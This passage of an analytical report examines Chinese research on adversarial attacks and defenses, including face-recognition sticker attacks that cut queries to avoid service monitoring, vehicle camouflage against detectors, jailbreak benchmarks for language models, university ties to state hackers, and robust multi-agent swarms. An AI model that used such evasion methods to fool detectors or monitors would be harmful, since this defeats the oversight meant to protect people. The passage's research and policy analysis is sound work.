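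Wei's group has studied attacks on face recognition. In one, the attacker puts ordinary cartoon stickers on the face and searches for the position and angle that best fool the system, without designing a pattern. Another searches for the pattern and its position together, which cuts the number of trial pictures the attacker must submit from thousands to dozens. This would make the attack much harder for a company to detect by monitoring its service for suspicious requests.

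The survey by Wei and colleagues, since updated to cover 2015 to 2025, gives defenses more space than the academy's surveys did. It groups them by whether they clean or inspect an image before it reaches the model, strengthen the model itself (for instance by adversarial training), or check the model's output afterwards. The attacks it covers target face recognition, self-driving cars, security surveillance, robots and remote sensing (images from aircraft and satellites), of which only remote sensing is close to military reconnaissance.

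### Comparing more than a thousand networks

Researchers who want a robust model usually start with a standard network and add a defense. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) studied how much robustness depends on earlier choices, namely the network's design and the ordinary details of its training. If those choices matter more than the defense, a comparison of defenses on different networks can credit a defense with robustness that came from the network or its training.

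The team tested 49 existing network designs and 1,200 more generated by a search program on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The tests covered three kinds of noise. Adversarial noise came from nine attacks at three strengths. Natural noise included corrupted pictures and unusual photographs. System noise came from differences in the software that decodes and resizes a picture, which can change a model's answer even when the photograph is the same.

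Tang and colleagues measured robustness to an attack as the share of attempts that fail. They also reported a stricter "worst-case" figure, which counts a picture only if the model withstands every one of several attacks on it. One network withstood 36.6% of PGD attacks but scored 9.6% in the worst case. Another network, with almost the same size and accuracy on unaltered pictures, scored 23.7% and 4.1%. A buyer who saw only the PGD figures would have overestimated the robustness of both networks, and the gap between the two networks shows that design alone made a large difference.

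Most of the networks were either convolutional networks, which examine small neighborhoods of a picture and combine the results, or transformers, which compare distant parts of the picture directly and also underlie today's language models. At similar sizes and with the same training, convolutional networks coped better with natural and system noise, while transformers coped better with adversarial attacks. An army that wanted a camera to work in fog and rain, the goal of one of the PLA's 2018 grant topics, might therefore choose a different network from an army that expected enemy trucks to be painted to fool the camera.

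Adversarial training also affected the network families differently. When the researchers trained only on adversarial pictures, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 76.3% to 57.8% for a common convolutional network but only from 66.6% to 60.1% for a transformer. They then trained on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial pictures, and the table shows the transformer's results under two recipes. The "basic" recipe gave every network family the same simple training and used strong adversarial pictures. The "full" recipe added the techniques engineers normally use for transformers and used very weak adversarial pictures.

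| Test | Basic recipe | Basic, with adversarial pictures | Full recipe | Full, with adversarial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 66.7% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Worst case, weak attacks | 22.3% | 51.7% | 18.7% | 75.8% |
| Worst case, medium attacks | 0.1% | 22.3% | under 0.1% | 17.9% |
| Worst case, strong attacks | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | under 0.1% |

A weak attack of the most common type may change each color value by up to half a step on a scale of 255, a medium one by up to two steps and a strong one by up to eight. The network with the best score against weak attacks, 75.8%, has almost no protection against strong ones because it was trained on adversarial images with changes of only half a step. The network trained on changes of 16 steps does worse against weak attacks but keeps some protection at every strength. For anyone expecting strong attacks, the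 weak-attack scores alone would rank the two networks in the wrong order.

Tang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is "universally effective" for transformers, which is too strong. Even the better network resisted strong attacks on only one in 13 pictures, and the detailed tests covered just one transformer and one network of a related type. Training every network the same way made their ranking of the families fair, but it lowered the transformer's ordinary accuracy by more than eight points, so the ranking describes networks that few engineers would use in that form.

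Larger networks were usually more robust than smaller ones of the same family, but this was not reliably true of the lightweight networks that fit on a phone or a drone. Changing the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training helped more. For one lightweight network, it raised robustness to a weak PGD attack from 11.4% to 21.6% and ordinary accuracy by more than four points. Training first on a much larger set of photographs made both families more robust to natural noise but less robust in the worst-case attack tests.

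Four of the 12 authors gave Beihang as their affiliation and three gave SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for face recognition. The others were at Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, Oxford and JD, a Chinese online retailer. In May 2020 the Trump administration had effectively suspended visas for most students, alumni and employees of the Seven Sons, according to a Harvard Kennedy School paper (2024), but visa restrictions don't prevent co-authorship. CCAS, an Indian research group on China, cites a report that found more than 250 published collaborations between US-based scholars and the Seven Sons.

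*RobustART* has no funding statement between its conclusion and its references, where authors usually put one, so its link to the military is through Beihang, as with the camouflage paper. The team put its software and more than 100 trained models online, where a PLA institute, an American contractor or a student can use them on the same terms.

### What carried over to language models

The group worked with other kinds of input before turning to language models. In 2024 Jiakai Wang and others published an attack on machine translation designed, like the 2021 camouflage, to fool the model with something people won't notice. That year the group also published an attack on models that process pictures and text together. In 2025 it published a paper on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

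Part of the method carried over from images to language models with little change. Every study of attacks needs a threat model that defines who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and may change, and what counts as success. As with image models, it matters whether the attacker has the weights, and an attack computed on one language model may work on another.

The limit on what an attacker may change did not carry over from images to language models. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, or the model's mistake would mean nothing. A chatbot user can type anything and has no reason to hide it, so a jailbreak has to be defined by the model's answer, not by how far the prompt is from an innocent request.

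Searching for an attack also works differently for text than for images. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, see how the model's score changes, and continue in the same direction if that helps, but words can't be changed by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a text of only 20 pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, so automatic methods have to guess which replacements to try, and many attackers write persuasive text by hand instead.

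The worst-case measure became more important in benchmark design. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of hostile requests, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^100). The single-attempt rate would make the model look far safer than it is.

Language models' answers are harder to score than image classifications. A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph is harmful, and researchers often use another language model to do this. If 20 of 1,000 hostile requests produce a harmful answer, and the judging model catches 18 of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49, the benchmark will report 67 harmful answers instead of 20. Two laboratories with different judges could rank the same models differently. Definitions of harm also vary among developers and governments, whereas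 people generally agree on whether a picture shows a truck.

Developers protect language models with a method similar to adversarial training. They collect jailbreaks, write the refusals they want and train the model on them. Adversarial training makes image models less accurate on ordinary pictures, while this method makes language models refuse some harmless requests. In the image tests, protection depended heavily on the attacks used in training. Language models probably have the same weakness, because users can always invent new ways of asking.

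The older methods are relevant again for models that accept pictures, since a user can attack these models through the image as well as the text. Physical attacks are also relevant again for systems that act in the world. The publication database entry *Jiakai Wang* lists two 2025 papers on testing self-driving cars, one of them about a platform for adversarial tests, and a safety benchmark called AGENTSAFE.

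Jailbreak research is the part of Beihang's work closest to alignment, but the tests are still designed around a hostile user. A model pursuing its own aims could pass them by refusing every jailbreak.

### Jiakai Wang and Zhongguancun Laboratory

Jiakai Wang received a doctorate from Beihang in 2022, with Xianglong Liu as one of two supervisors, and then moved to Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing. In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues published *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression*, a follow-up to the 2021 camouflage paper. It lists affiliations with the laboratory, Beihang and a university in Henan Province.

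The laboratory and Beihang also jointly train doctoral students. A NAPGuard co-author began an engineering doctorate in the joint program in 2023, with Xianglong Liu and Wang among the supervisors. Wang has also been a doctoral supervisor at Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, since June 2025.

Zhongguancun Laboratory also has ties outside Beihang. Hang Su, a Tsinghua researcher, lists it as a second affiliation in Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, a benchmark similar to *RobustART*. The laboratory seems to be a state research institute, since Wang's rank there, associate researcher, is one that Chinese state institutes use. Wang's website does not name the laboratory's funder, so the affiliation alone can't establish whether a paper has military funding.

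Many other Beihang graduates go directly into the defense industry. CSET's table of the universities that sent the most 2019 graduates to the large state-owned defense companies lists Beihang second, after Northwestern Polytechnical University with 963. CSET counted graduates in all subjects, so the table does not show how many had studied AI or AI robustness.

### Does defense choose the topics?

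The argument that defense ties steer the research relies mainly on what the group studies and where it works. Vehicle camouflage has an obvious military use, and researchers at a university that gets most of its research money from defense would know that. Members of the group co-wrote the 2023 survey with the academy's camouflage researchers. Others at Beihang study the robustness of cooperating robots, which interests any military that plans to use drone swarms.

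The group could also have taken these topics from research worldwide. Wei and colleagues list three attacks on vehicle detectors from 2019 and 2020, before Beihang's own, and trace interest in physical attacks to work from 2016 to 2018 on printed pictures, face recognition and traffic signs. The camouflage papers therefore can't settle the question, because the group would probably have written them in either case.

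Work on topics that the field neglects but a military wants would be better evidence that a defense sponsor directed the program. NUDT's radar work comes closer to that. Wang's selected publications include nothing on radar, and their titles mention shop checkouts, counting people in crowds, locating a device by Wi-Fi, speech recognition and translation. Some of these have security uses, but such a sponsor is unlikely to have started with shop checkouts.

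Industry's influence is easier to trace. The test for system noise in *RobustART* came from an earlier paper by five people, including the three SenseTime employees on the *RobustART* team. Differences between image decoders, one source of this noise, are a problem for a company that installs the same model on many kinds of device, and SenseTime's employees brought that problem to the benchmark.

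Wei's public list of projects also supports the second explanation. It includes three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, two from the China Postdoctoral Science Foundation and one from a national program for talented researchers. A researcher might leave a classified project off such a list, so it may cover only the open work. The laboratories that the two groups name, one for software development and one for virtual reality, look like ordinary state key laboratories, though English names are not a reliable guide.

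On this evidence, defense funders probably did not choose most of the published topics. They may not have needed to, since civilian funders already pay for research that a military could use. For example, Wei's talent-program grant (2025–2027) is for "Robust Object Recognition under the Complex and Adversarial Environment", a title that could also appear in a PLA call for proposals.

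## Tsinghua and Zhejiang: civilian universities with military and state-security ties

The defense industry relies on Beihang and the rest of the Seven Sons for staff and research. Tsinghua University and Zhejiang University have broader purposes and rank among China's strongest universities. Their researchers have published well-known work on fooling and protecting AI models. Both universities also have ties to the military or to the state's hackers, which is not unusual. ASPI finds that dozens of China's top universities have deepened their research partnerships with state-owned defense companies. Showing that such ties extend to the people who study AI security is much harder.

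### Defense research at Tsinghua

*China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, published on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, reports that Tsinghua has at least eight defense laboratories, including one that works on air-to-air missiles. In 2013 China's nuclear weapons program sponsored 40 Tsinghua doctoral students, who had to work for it after they graduated. The article also mentions cyberattacks linked to Tsinghua's internet servers, including attacks on Tibetan dissidents. The cyberattacks are weaker evidence of state ties, because hackers often route attacks through other people's machines.

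Tsinghua's filing rules show that the university routinely handles defense projects. Under rules adopted in 2017 and revised in June 2025, Tsinghua University (2025) requires staff to archive the records of projects assigned by the "military side" (军口), from research to the development of particular models of equipment. Companion rules from Tsinghua University (2025) cover applications for defense laboratories, payments, security and quality certificates, and agreements with defense organizations. One office within the research administration manages all defense projects. Staff must keep the calls for proposals, budgets and contracts, so the university's archive probably holds a record of which AI researchers received military funding, but outsiders can't see it.

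### The 100-million-yuan project

In June 2018 a Tsinghua vice president, You Zheng, published an article praising the university's contribution to military-civil fusion in AI. Kania translated part of it in *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. You Zheng wrote that the team of Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, had taken on a project about AI for combat in which people and machines cooperate. The project had more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) from a "Special Zone" for defense innovation under the CMC's Science and Technology Commission.

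That is more than 30 times the 3 million yuan that a key project can get from the 173 Program's technical field fund, and five times the largest published AI contract that Fedasiuk and colleagues found for 2020. You's article also helps identify the sponsor of the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone, which appears in some funding lines. The name is slightly different in Kania's translation, but it is very likely the same program, so a paper that credits the Special Zone probably received CMC funding.

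In the article, You also praised the team's work on adversarial attack and defense and named Jun Zhu, then an associate professor and now one of China's best-known researchers on AI robustness, as a member. The article therefore places Zhu on a team that held a large military project. But You listed the project and the adversarial research as separate achievements and did not say that one funded the other. You was also writing to promote Tsinghua's service to the country, so he had a reason to mention everything the team could take credit for.

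### Jun Zhu's robustness group

The achievement You singled out was the Tsinghua team's win of all three titles in a contest organized by Google. Teams submitted attacks and defenses that the organizers ran against each other, so attackers did not know which models they would face. Winning depended on making adversarial examples that transfer, meaning they also fool models the attacker has never seen.

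Yinpeng Dong, then a student in the group, is known for a simple way to improve transfer. An attacker usually changes a picture in several small steps, each in the direction that most increases their own model's error. Some of those directions reflect quirks of that one model. Dong's method keeps a running total of the directions and follows the total, so pushes that alternately brighten and darken a pixel mostly cancel, while pushes in the same direction add up. The pixels that change most are then the ones pushed consistently in one direction, and these changes are more likely to affect other models too.

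The group, whose senior members include Hang Su, has since concentrated on measuring robustness, as in the 2023 benchmark of image classifiers by Liu, Dong and colleagues. *Competition on robust deep learning* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) discusses contests as a way to make models more robust and describes adversarial examples as a danger to face recognition, self-driving cars, robots and healthcare.

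The competition paper lists one grant from the National Key R&D Program, four from the National Natural Science Foundation, and none from a military body. Two of the foundation's grant numbers begin with U, which marks a joint fund with an outside partner, such as a province or a company. The funding line doesn't name the partners. The foundation also runs a joint fund, NSAF, with the nuclear weapons academy, so a reader would need to look up both numbers to rule out defense money.

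The authors' affiliations include Tsinghua's joint machine-learning center with the German company Bosch, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, and two state laboratories in Guangdong. Foreign analysts have linked Tsinghua to a laboratory for military-civil fusion in advanced defense technology, but that laboratory doesn't appear in the affiliations, the funding line, or You's description of Zhang's team, as translated. No published document described here links Zhu's group to it.

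The missing military grant is weak evidence about the group's earlier work, because the project You described was under way by 2018 and had probably ended by 2023. Papers the group published between about 2017 and 2021 would be better evidence, and any that credited the Special Zone would be military-funded.

Zhu's group also has a commercial offshoot, RealAI, which grew out of Tsinghua's AI institute in 2018 and sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. The competition paper does not list the company as an affiliation. A company can sell to the military without receiving a research grant, and any public record of the sale would be a procurement notice. Tsinghua won the PLA contract for "AI adversarial virtual targets" for drones that McFaul and colleagues found, but they do not connect it to Zhu's group.

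Two years later, You co-wrote an article that returned to military-civil fusion. *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares AI with nuclear and solar power and concludes that AI's robustness and security still need work. It recommends that the military first adopt finished civilian results, that the two sides then innovate together, and that military demand finally drive civilian demand. In the first step, the military would build on work such as papers with only civilian grants. The article is advice to policymakers and does not show that this transfer took place, but civilian funding does not rule out later military use.

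### Zhejiang's groups and the PhyCamo camouflage

Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, has a large cybersecurity school. Its researchers, including Kui Ren and Shouling Ji, study attacks on AI models, such as data poisoning and backdoors, and defenses against them. Jinyin Chen and Haibin Zheng work on similar problems at the Institute of Cyberspace Security of Zhejiang University of Technology, a separate university in the same city. The two groups cooperate. In 2022 Zheng, Chen, Ji and others published a defense called GRIP-GAN and a method for finding unfair behavior in neural networks. Zhejiang Lab, a state laboratory also in Hangzhou, is a different institution from both universities.

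*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a vehicle camouflage that competes directly with those from Beihang and the Academy of Military Sciences. Three of its four authors are at Zhejiang University of Technology and one is at Zhejiang University.

Most earlier camouflage was designed to disrupt the boxes that a detector draws. A detector uses an encoder to turn the picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which later layers use to place the boxes. Zhang and colleagues attack both the embedding and the boxes. They compare the embeddings of the same road with an ordinary car, with the camouflaged car, and with no car. They then adjust the pattern to make the camouflaged car's embedding more like the empty road's and less like the ordinary car's.

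Suppose the camouflaged picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the ordinary car and 0.4 to the empty road, where 1 is a perfect match. A better pattern might change these to 0.5 and 0.8, leaving the later layers with little evidence of a car. The paper's printed formula has the two similarity terms in the wrong order, so minimizing it would make the camouflaged car more similar to the ordinary one. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite aim, but copying the formula into code would ruin the pattern.

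The researchers also needed pictures from many distances. They shrank the pictures they had and used an image generator to fill in the missing surroundings, imitating a camera that has moved back, rather than rendering or photographing more scenes. To improve transfer by making the pattern less dependent on one model, they made random changes to each picture before it entered the encoder and reversed them afterwards. Dong's running total serves the same purpose.

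For the physical test, the researchers computed patterns to attack YOLO-V3 and wrapped them around a 1:64 scale model Audi about 7 centimeters long. The table shows how often the attack worked on four detectors.

| Camouflage | YOLO-V3 | YOLO-V5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang, 2021 | 37% | 10% | 31% | 49% |
| Beihang and Zhongguancun Laboratory, 2024 | 41% | 12% | 33% | 52% |
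| Academy of Military Sciences, 2021 | 51% | 28% | 49% | 56% |
| *PhyCamo* | 75% | 69% | 75% | 80% |

*PhyCamo* worked in 75% of cases on average, against 46% for the academy's pattern. Zhang and colleagues did not always rebuild the older methods in full. They trained each method's main formula under their own conditions, so the table compares formulas rather than finished camouflage. In the same part of the paper, the text gives an average success rate of 90% against YOLO-V3 while the table gives 75%, with no explanation for the difference. They also admit that the pattern can't handle the blur that comes with distance, a serious limit for a vehicle hiding from a drone.

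Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a tank as well as on cars and pedestrians, using 900 pictures that they made from different distances, directions and heights. They also report that training detectors on *PhyCamo* pictures makes the detectors more robust, a step that the academy's group left out of its camouflage papers. The results for both the tank and the training are in an online supplement.

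Despite the tank, *PhyCamo* lists only civilian funding, with two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, one from the National Key R&D Program, and three from Zhejiang Province. No author lists a PLA affiliation. However, Chen and Zheng have published on robustness since at least 2020, and a defense key laboratory could have paid for some of that work, so each earlier paper would have to be checked separately.

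The firmest connection between Zhejiang University and military robustness research is Donghua Wang, the first author of most of the academy's camouflage papers.

### Six universities and the state's hackers

*Academics, AI, and APTs*, a March 2021 CSET report by Dakota Cary, identified Zhejiang University as one of six Chinese universities that had connections with advanced persistent threats (APTs) and whose staff were publishing on machine learning and cybersecurity. An APT is a skilled hacking group that keeps up its attacks for years, and most known APTs work for a government. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, described the evidence in detail in *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research*.

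| University | Reported connection with state-backed hackers | Examples of published research |
|---|---|---|
| Hainan | A professor took part in the operations of APT40 | Early warning of attacks that flood a network with traffic |
| Southeast | A professor and a state-security contractor held a 2014 contest that gave points for hacking real U.S. targets | Detecting unusual activity on networks |
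| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Staff wrote papers with members of APT1, a PLA unit | Finding malicious links, infected computers and software flaws |
| Xidian | A joint graduate program with an arm of the Ministry of State Security | Finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws |
| Zhejiang | Many military hackers studied there | Poisoning, backdoors and other attacks on AI models |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | APT1 recruited there | Finding and classifying software bugs |

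The connections differ greatly in strength. The Hainan professor helped run attacks, and the malware in the Southeast contest also appeared in the theft of data from Anthem, an American health insurer. The evidence against Zhejiang is that the military hires its graduates. The Record notes that nobody has tied Zhejiang to a particular hacking campaign, and that Harbin Institute of Technology took no direct part in any attack. CSET's summary overstates the case for these two by saying that all six universities "previously worked with" state hacking teams.

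Most of the research in Cary's study uses AI to protect computers. Cary found that research on attacking and defending AI systems themselves was less common, with programs at only two of the six universities. Zhejiang's work is the clearest example of this second kind of research.

Students at Zhejiang can take classes on attacking and defending AI systems alongside classes on writing intelligence reports, according to Cary's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (CSET, 2022). Cary sees the intelligence classes as a sign of who the university expects to hire its students, since few employers outside national security need that training. This is plausible but not conclusive, because private security companies also sell reports on hacking groups and hire people who can write them.

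The Record's account covers 51 machine-learning papers from Harbin, of which 49 were about medicine and two repeated familiar ideas about security. CSET suggests that Harbin publishes so little on security because its clearance for top-secret projects keeps researchers from publishing the rest of their work. It points to government reports and the university's own descriptions of its laboratories. This explanation may be right, but a method that treats both many papers and few papers as signs of secret work could find such signs at any university. The evidence on recruitment is better, since old web pages show that many graduates of Harbin's cybersecurity school from 2008 to 2014 went to the PLA's 54th Research Institute, which used to belong to the military's electronic-warfare department.

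Cary argues that the six universities' AI research could be used in attacks, because the same universities have passed on techniques and people before, but he does not show that any of it has been. A successful transfer would also be hard to detect. Staffan Truvé, a co-founder of the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that outsiders could hardly distinguish an AI-based attack from an ordinary one unless its speed or volume gave it away.

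### Money from state security and the police

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, is more visible in these universities as a teacher and recruiter than as a sponsor of research. Since 2017 an arm of its 13th Bureau, which managed the APT3 hackers, has run the joint graduate program with Xidian, and its employees reportedly give students hands-on training. The bureau also published an article on trends in machine learning and cybersecurity by the director of a research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong. This shows an interest in the subject, but publishing an article takes little commitment.

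The best evidence of funding is for Southeast University, which repeatedly received money from government information-warfare projects. The professor behind the 2014 contest held grants from three secretive programs for information security research, but The Record does not name the programs or the agencies behind them. The professor now studies anomaly detection, which protects networks rather than AI models.

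Funding lines in this field may reveal little, as a paper from Xidian illustrates. Its author concluded that machine learning could strengthen cyber defenses and help find software flaws. The work was funded by the "Unclassified Projects Fund" of a state laboratory for information security. The fund's name implies that the laboratory also has classified projects, which would leave no public funding line. It doesn't indicate which ministry, if any, wanted the unclassified ones.

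The evidence on the police is even weaker. CSET describes a National Cybersecurity Center, overseen by a committee of the party's highest-ranking members, that is supposed to supply talent and technology to the hacking teams of the Ministry of State Security, the PLA and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The police ministry's inclusion shows that it wants skilled hackers, but not that it pays for research on AI robustness.

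None of these sources identifies a grant from state security or the police for research on adversarial examples, backdoors or other weaknesses of AI models. The police have uses for such research, since they rely on face recognition that a printed pattern might fool. They may pay for it through contracts with companies, funds with neutral names or their own institutes, none of which would be easy to recognize in an academic paper. The published record therefore supports the claim that the security services recruit from universities that study AI security, but not yet that they fund the work.

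### A shared campus, a shared person and a shared grant

A shared campus is the weakest of the usual grounds for calling a paper "military," though people often rely on where a paper was written. If location were enough, Tsinghua's formal defense ties would make every paper by its staff military-linked, including papers on cancer and medieval poetry. The same reasoning would link the competition paper from Zhu's group to a military base, because one of its affiliations is an electronic engineering institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose information security school once shared a site with the base. The base is irrelevant to a contest for robust image classifiers.

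A person who has worked on both sides is better evidence, because people carry methods with them. Zhu belonged to a team with a large CMC project, and the team could draw on whatever he knew about fooling models. Donghua Wang's two affiliations connect Zhejiang University to the academy in the same way. How much this proves depends on what the person did for the military or state security. A professor who ran a hacking contest for a state-security contractor differs from a student who later took a job with the PLA. These ties also don't show who wanted the research. The CMC might have asked Zhu to study adversarial examples, or it might have funded his team because its members were already good at them.

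A shared grant comes closest to showing that a military office wanted the work, since someone there approved a proposal and paid for it. But a team may credit a grant in a paper on another subject, and a 100-million-yuan project can support dozens of people whose papers have little in common. Still, a named grant can be checked and dated, while a general tie rarely can. *PhyCamo* includes testing on a tank but credits no such grant. The Tsinghua group's competition paper credits none either, although one of its authors had been on a military project five years earlier.

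The order of evidence would be different for state security. Intelligence services seldom identify themselves as funders, so a missing funding acknowledgment is much weaker evidence that no tie exists, and a person's record may be the only evidence available. The Southeast professor's funding from secretive programs would have been easy to overlook if his contest had not already drawn attention to him.

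## Unmanned systems: research on autonomy that can be trusted and controlled

Unlike an image classifier, a drone or robot vehicle can act on its own mistakes, so Chinese officials and defense writers ask for more than robustness in unmanned systems. They often use the words *kexin* (可信, "trustworthy") and *kekong* (可控, "controllable"). A trustworthy and controllable system should behave predictably, keep working when an enemy jams or deceives it, let an operator intervene, and pass tests before use. Chinese defense experts have complained that the PLA lacks standards for such tests.

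Robustness research covers only part of what makes autonomy trustworthy and controllable. A drone swarm could withstand every attack on its cameras and radios and still leave its operator unable to recall it. In Chinese industrial policy, *kekong* ("controllable") usually appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", meaning not dependent on foreign suppliers. A grant for "controllable" drone software may therefore concern where the chips come from rather than whether an operator can control the drone.

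### What officials promise

China's main statement on the subject is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In it, China asked all countries to keep the relevant weapons under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

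The following year, in a working paper for the same convention, China (2022) defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, carry out their whole mission without human intervention, cannot be stopped once active, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that go beyond human expectations. On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics, so the definition would exclude a drone that chooses and attacks people on its own but has a working abort command. China can support a ban on these terms and give up very little, since few armies would want a weapon that nobody can stop.

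Later statements are broader but less specific. Lt. Gen. He Lei, a former vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences, said in 2024 that humans should keep authority over life and death. In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the United Nations that military AI should remain "secure, reliable, and controllable", and the government returned to the subject in its arms control white paper that November. In March 2026, defense ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to prevent "technological runaway", according to China Daily (2026). Jiang was answering a question about the U.S. military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, so the statement was also a criticism of Washington.

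These statements were all public, and several were made for foreign audiences. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on military affairs, instead examined articles for Chinese soldiers in the PLA's newspaper. The number of articles that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share containing this message grew from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase. The analysis counted articles by combinations of keywords, so a stock phrase at the end of an article counts as much as a long argument.

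The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and a commander who leaves a decision to a machine also takes it away from the party. The PLA's promise to keep unmanned systems under human control is therefore probably sincere, at least for important decisions, although it has more to do with political authority than with AI safety.

By contrast, a text on future warfare (2024), apparently translated from Chinese and posted on the website of Andrew Erickson, an American specialist on the Chinese military, predicts that weapon systems with a weak center or none will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". A swarm without a center is attractive because an enemy can't disable it by destroying one command post, but its operator has no single place from which to stop it.

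### When one robot turns on the others

Engineers often train swarms by cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several robots, or "agents", learn together from one shared reward and come to rely on each other. An enemy can exploit this by hacking or capturing a single robot, and a broken robot can do similar damage by accident. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a real robot swarm. Simin Li of Beihang University wrote it with colleagues including Xianglong Liu and Aishan Liu, whose group also works on vehicle camouflage and language models.

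The group has since worked on defenses. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes a team of agents that each see only their own surroundings. Each chooses its actions from its history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far. A list of zeros and ones, φ, marks which agents are hostile, and the honest agents don't know the list. They should do well when nobody is hostile and also when the hostile agents do their worst. In symbols, the goal is to find the rule of behavior π that maximizes

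V(π) + average over φ of [ min over α of V(π, α, φ) ]

where V is the expected total reward and α is the behavior of the hostile agents.

In a team of ten robots, any one or more could be hostile, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations. Some earlier methods trained each robot as if all its teammates were hostile, which made it too cautious to cooperate. Others trained against the combinations one at a time and could not practice any of them enough. The Beihang method trains without hostile robots and subtracts from the reward a small penalty proportional to the mutual information between a robot's history and its actions.

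Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. If a neighboring robot turns left half the time and right half the time, a robot that always copies the neighbor has a mutual information of 1 bit with it. A robot that copies the neighbor three times out of four has 0.19 bits, and one that ignores the neighbor has none. With the penalty on mutual information, a robot learns to react to others only when doing so raises its reward by more than the penalty, so a hostile teammate has less influence. In a test on one StarCraft II map, a penalty weight of 0.0005 worked best. Larger weights kept the agents from using what they saw, and the team failed with or without an attacker.

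The researchers tested the method on six combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, where an attacker controlled one soldier and learned how to make the team lose. This made the tasks unwinnable, so they gave every team extra soldiers. Their method beat the alternatives on all six tasks. They then had ten e-puck2 robots, which are small and designed for teaching engineering, gather in one place in an arena two meters square. Their method earned an average reward 14.29% higher than the best alternative. The robots without any defense failed completely, and with the other defenses, a hostile robot still misled at least one teammate.

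The method also adds little training time. On the gathering task, each round of training took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 with no defense and 1.57 to 2.82 with the other methods.

The real-robot result is encouraging but narrow. Engineers trained the hostile robots in simulation too, and an attacker trained in the real arena might do better. The test also used ten robots on a flat indoor floor, without the wind, distance or jamming that drones face. The researchers call the method "provably" robust because they derive a lower bound on its performance under attack, but that bound could be far below the true performance and too low to be useful.

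### Learning whom to trust

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's other defense, in which each agent tracks which teammate may be hostile. A "Byzantine" agent is one that may do anything, whether through a fault or an enemy's control. Each agent starts with a belief about the others and updates it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

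Suppose an agent gives its teammate a 10% chance of being hostile, and the teammate then retreats from a fight. If honest agents retreat 5% of the time and hostile ones 50%, the probability of hostility rises to 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 53%. A second retreat raises it to 92%. A real agent can't do this calculation because it doesn't know how often honest and hostile teammates would take each action. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate the probability from the agent's history.

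They tested the method in three simulated games, including a StarCraft II battle in which four soldiers, one of them a traitor, fought three enemies. Without a good defense, a traitor that walked away drew two comrades after it and left the last one to face all three enemies. With the new method, the honest soldiers concentrated their fire and pulled wounded comrades back. Averaged over several kinds of attack and error, rewards were 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% higher than with the alternatives in the three games. The method did about as well as an ideal version that was given the traitor's identity.

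Li and colleagues prove that an agent using these beliefs does at least as well in the long run as one that always prepares for the average threat. The proof depends on the beliefs eventually becoming correct, which may not happen if a drone mission lasts only minutes or a hostile drone behaves perfectly until the decisive moment, giving the others nothing to learn from. The method also assumes that a single attacker controls the same agent throughout.

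In a much larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that protection against one kind of disturbance helps little against another. They ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotor drones, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment, sometimes for the whole team and sometimes for one agent. They measured both robustness during the disturbance and resilience, which is how well the team recovers afterwards.

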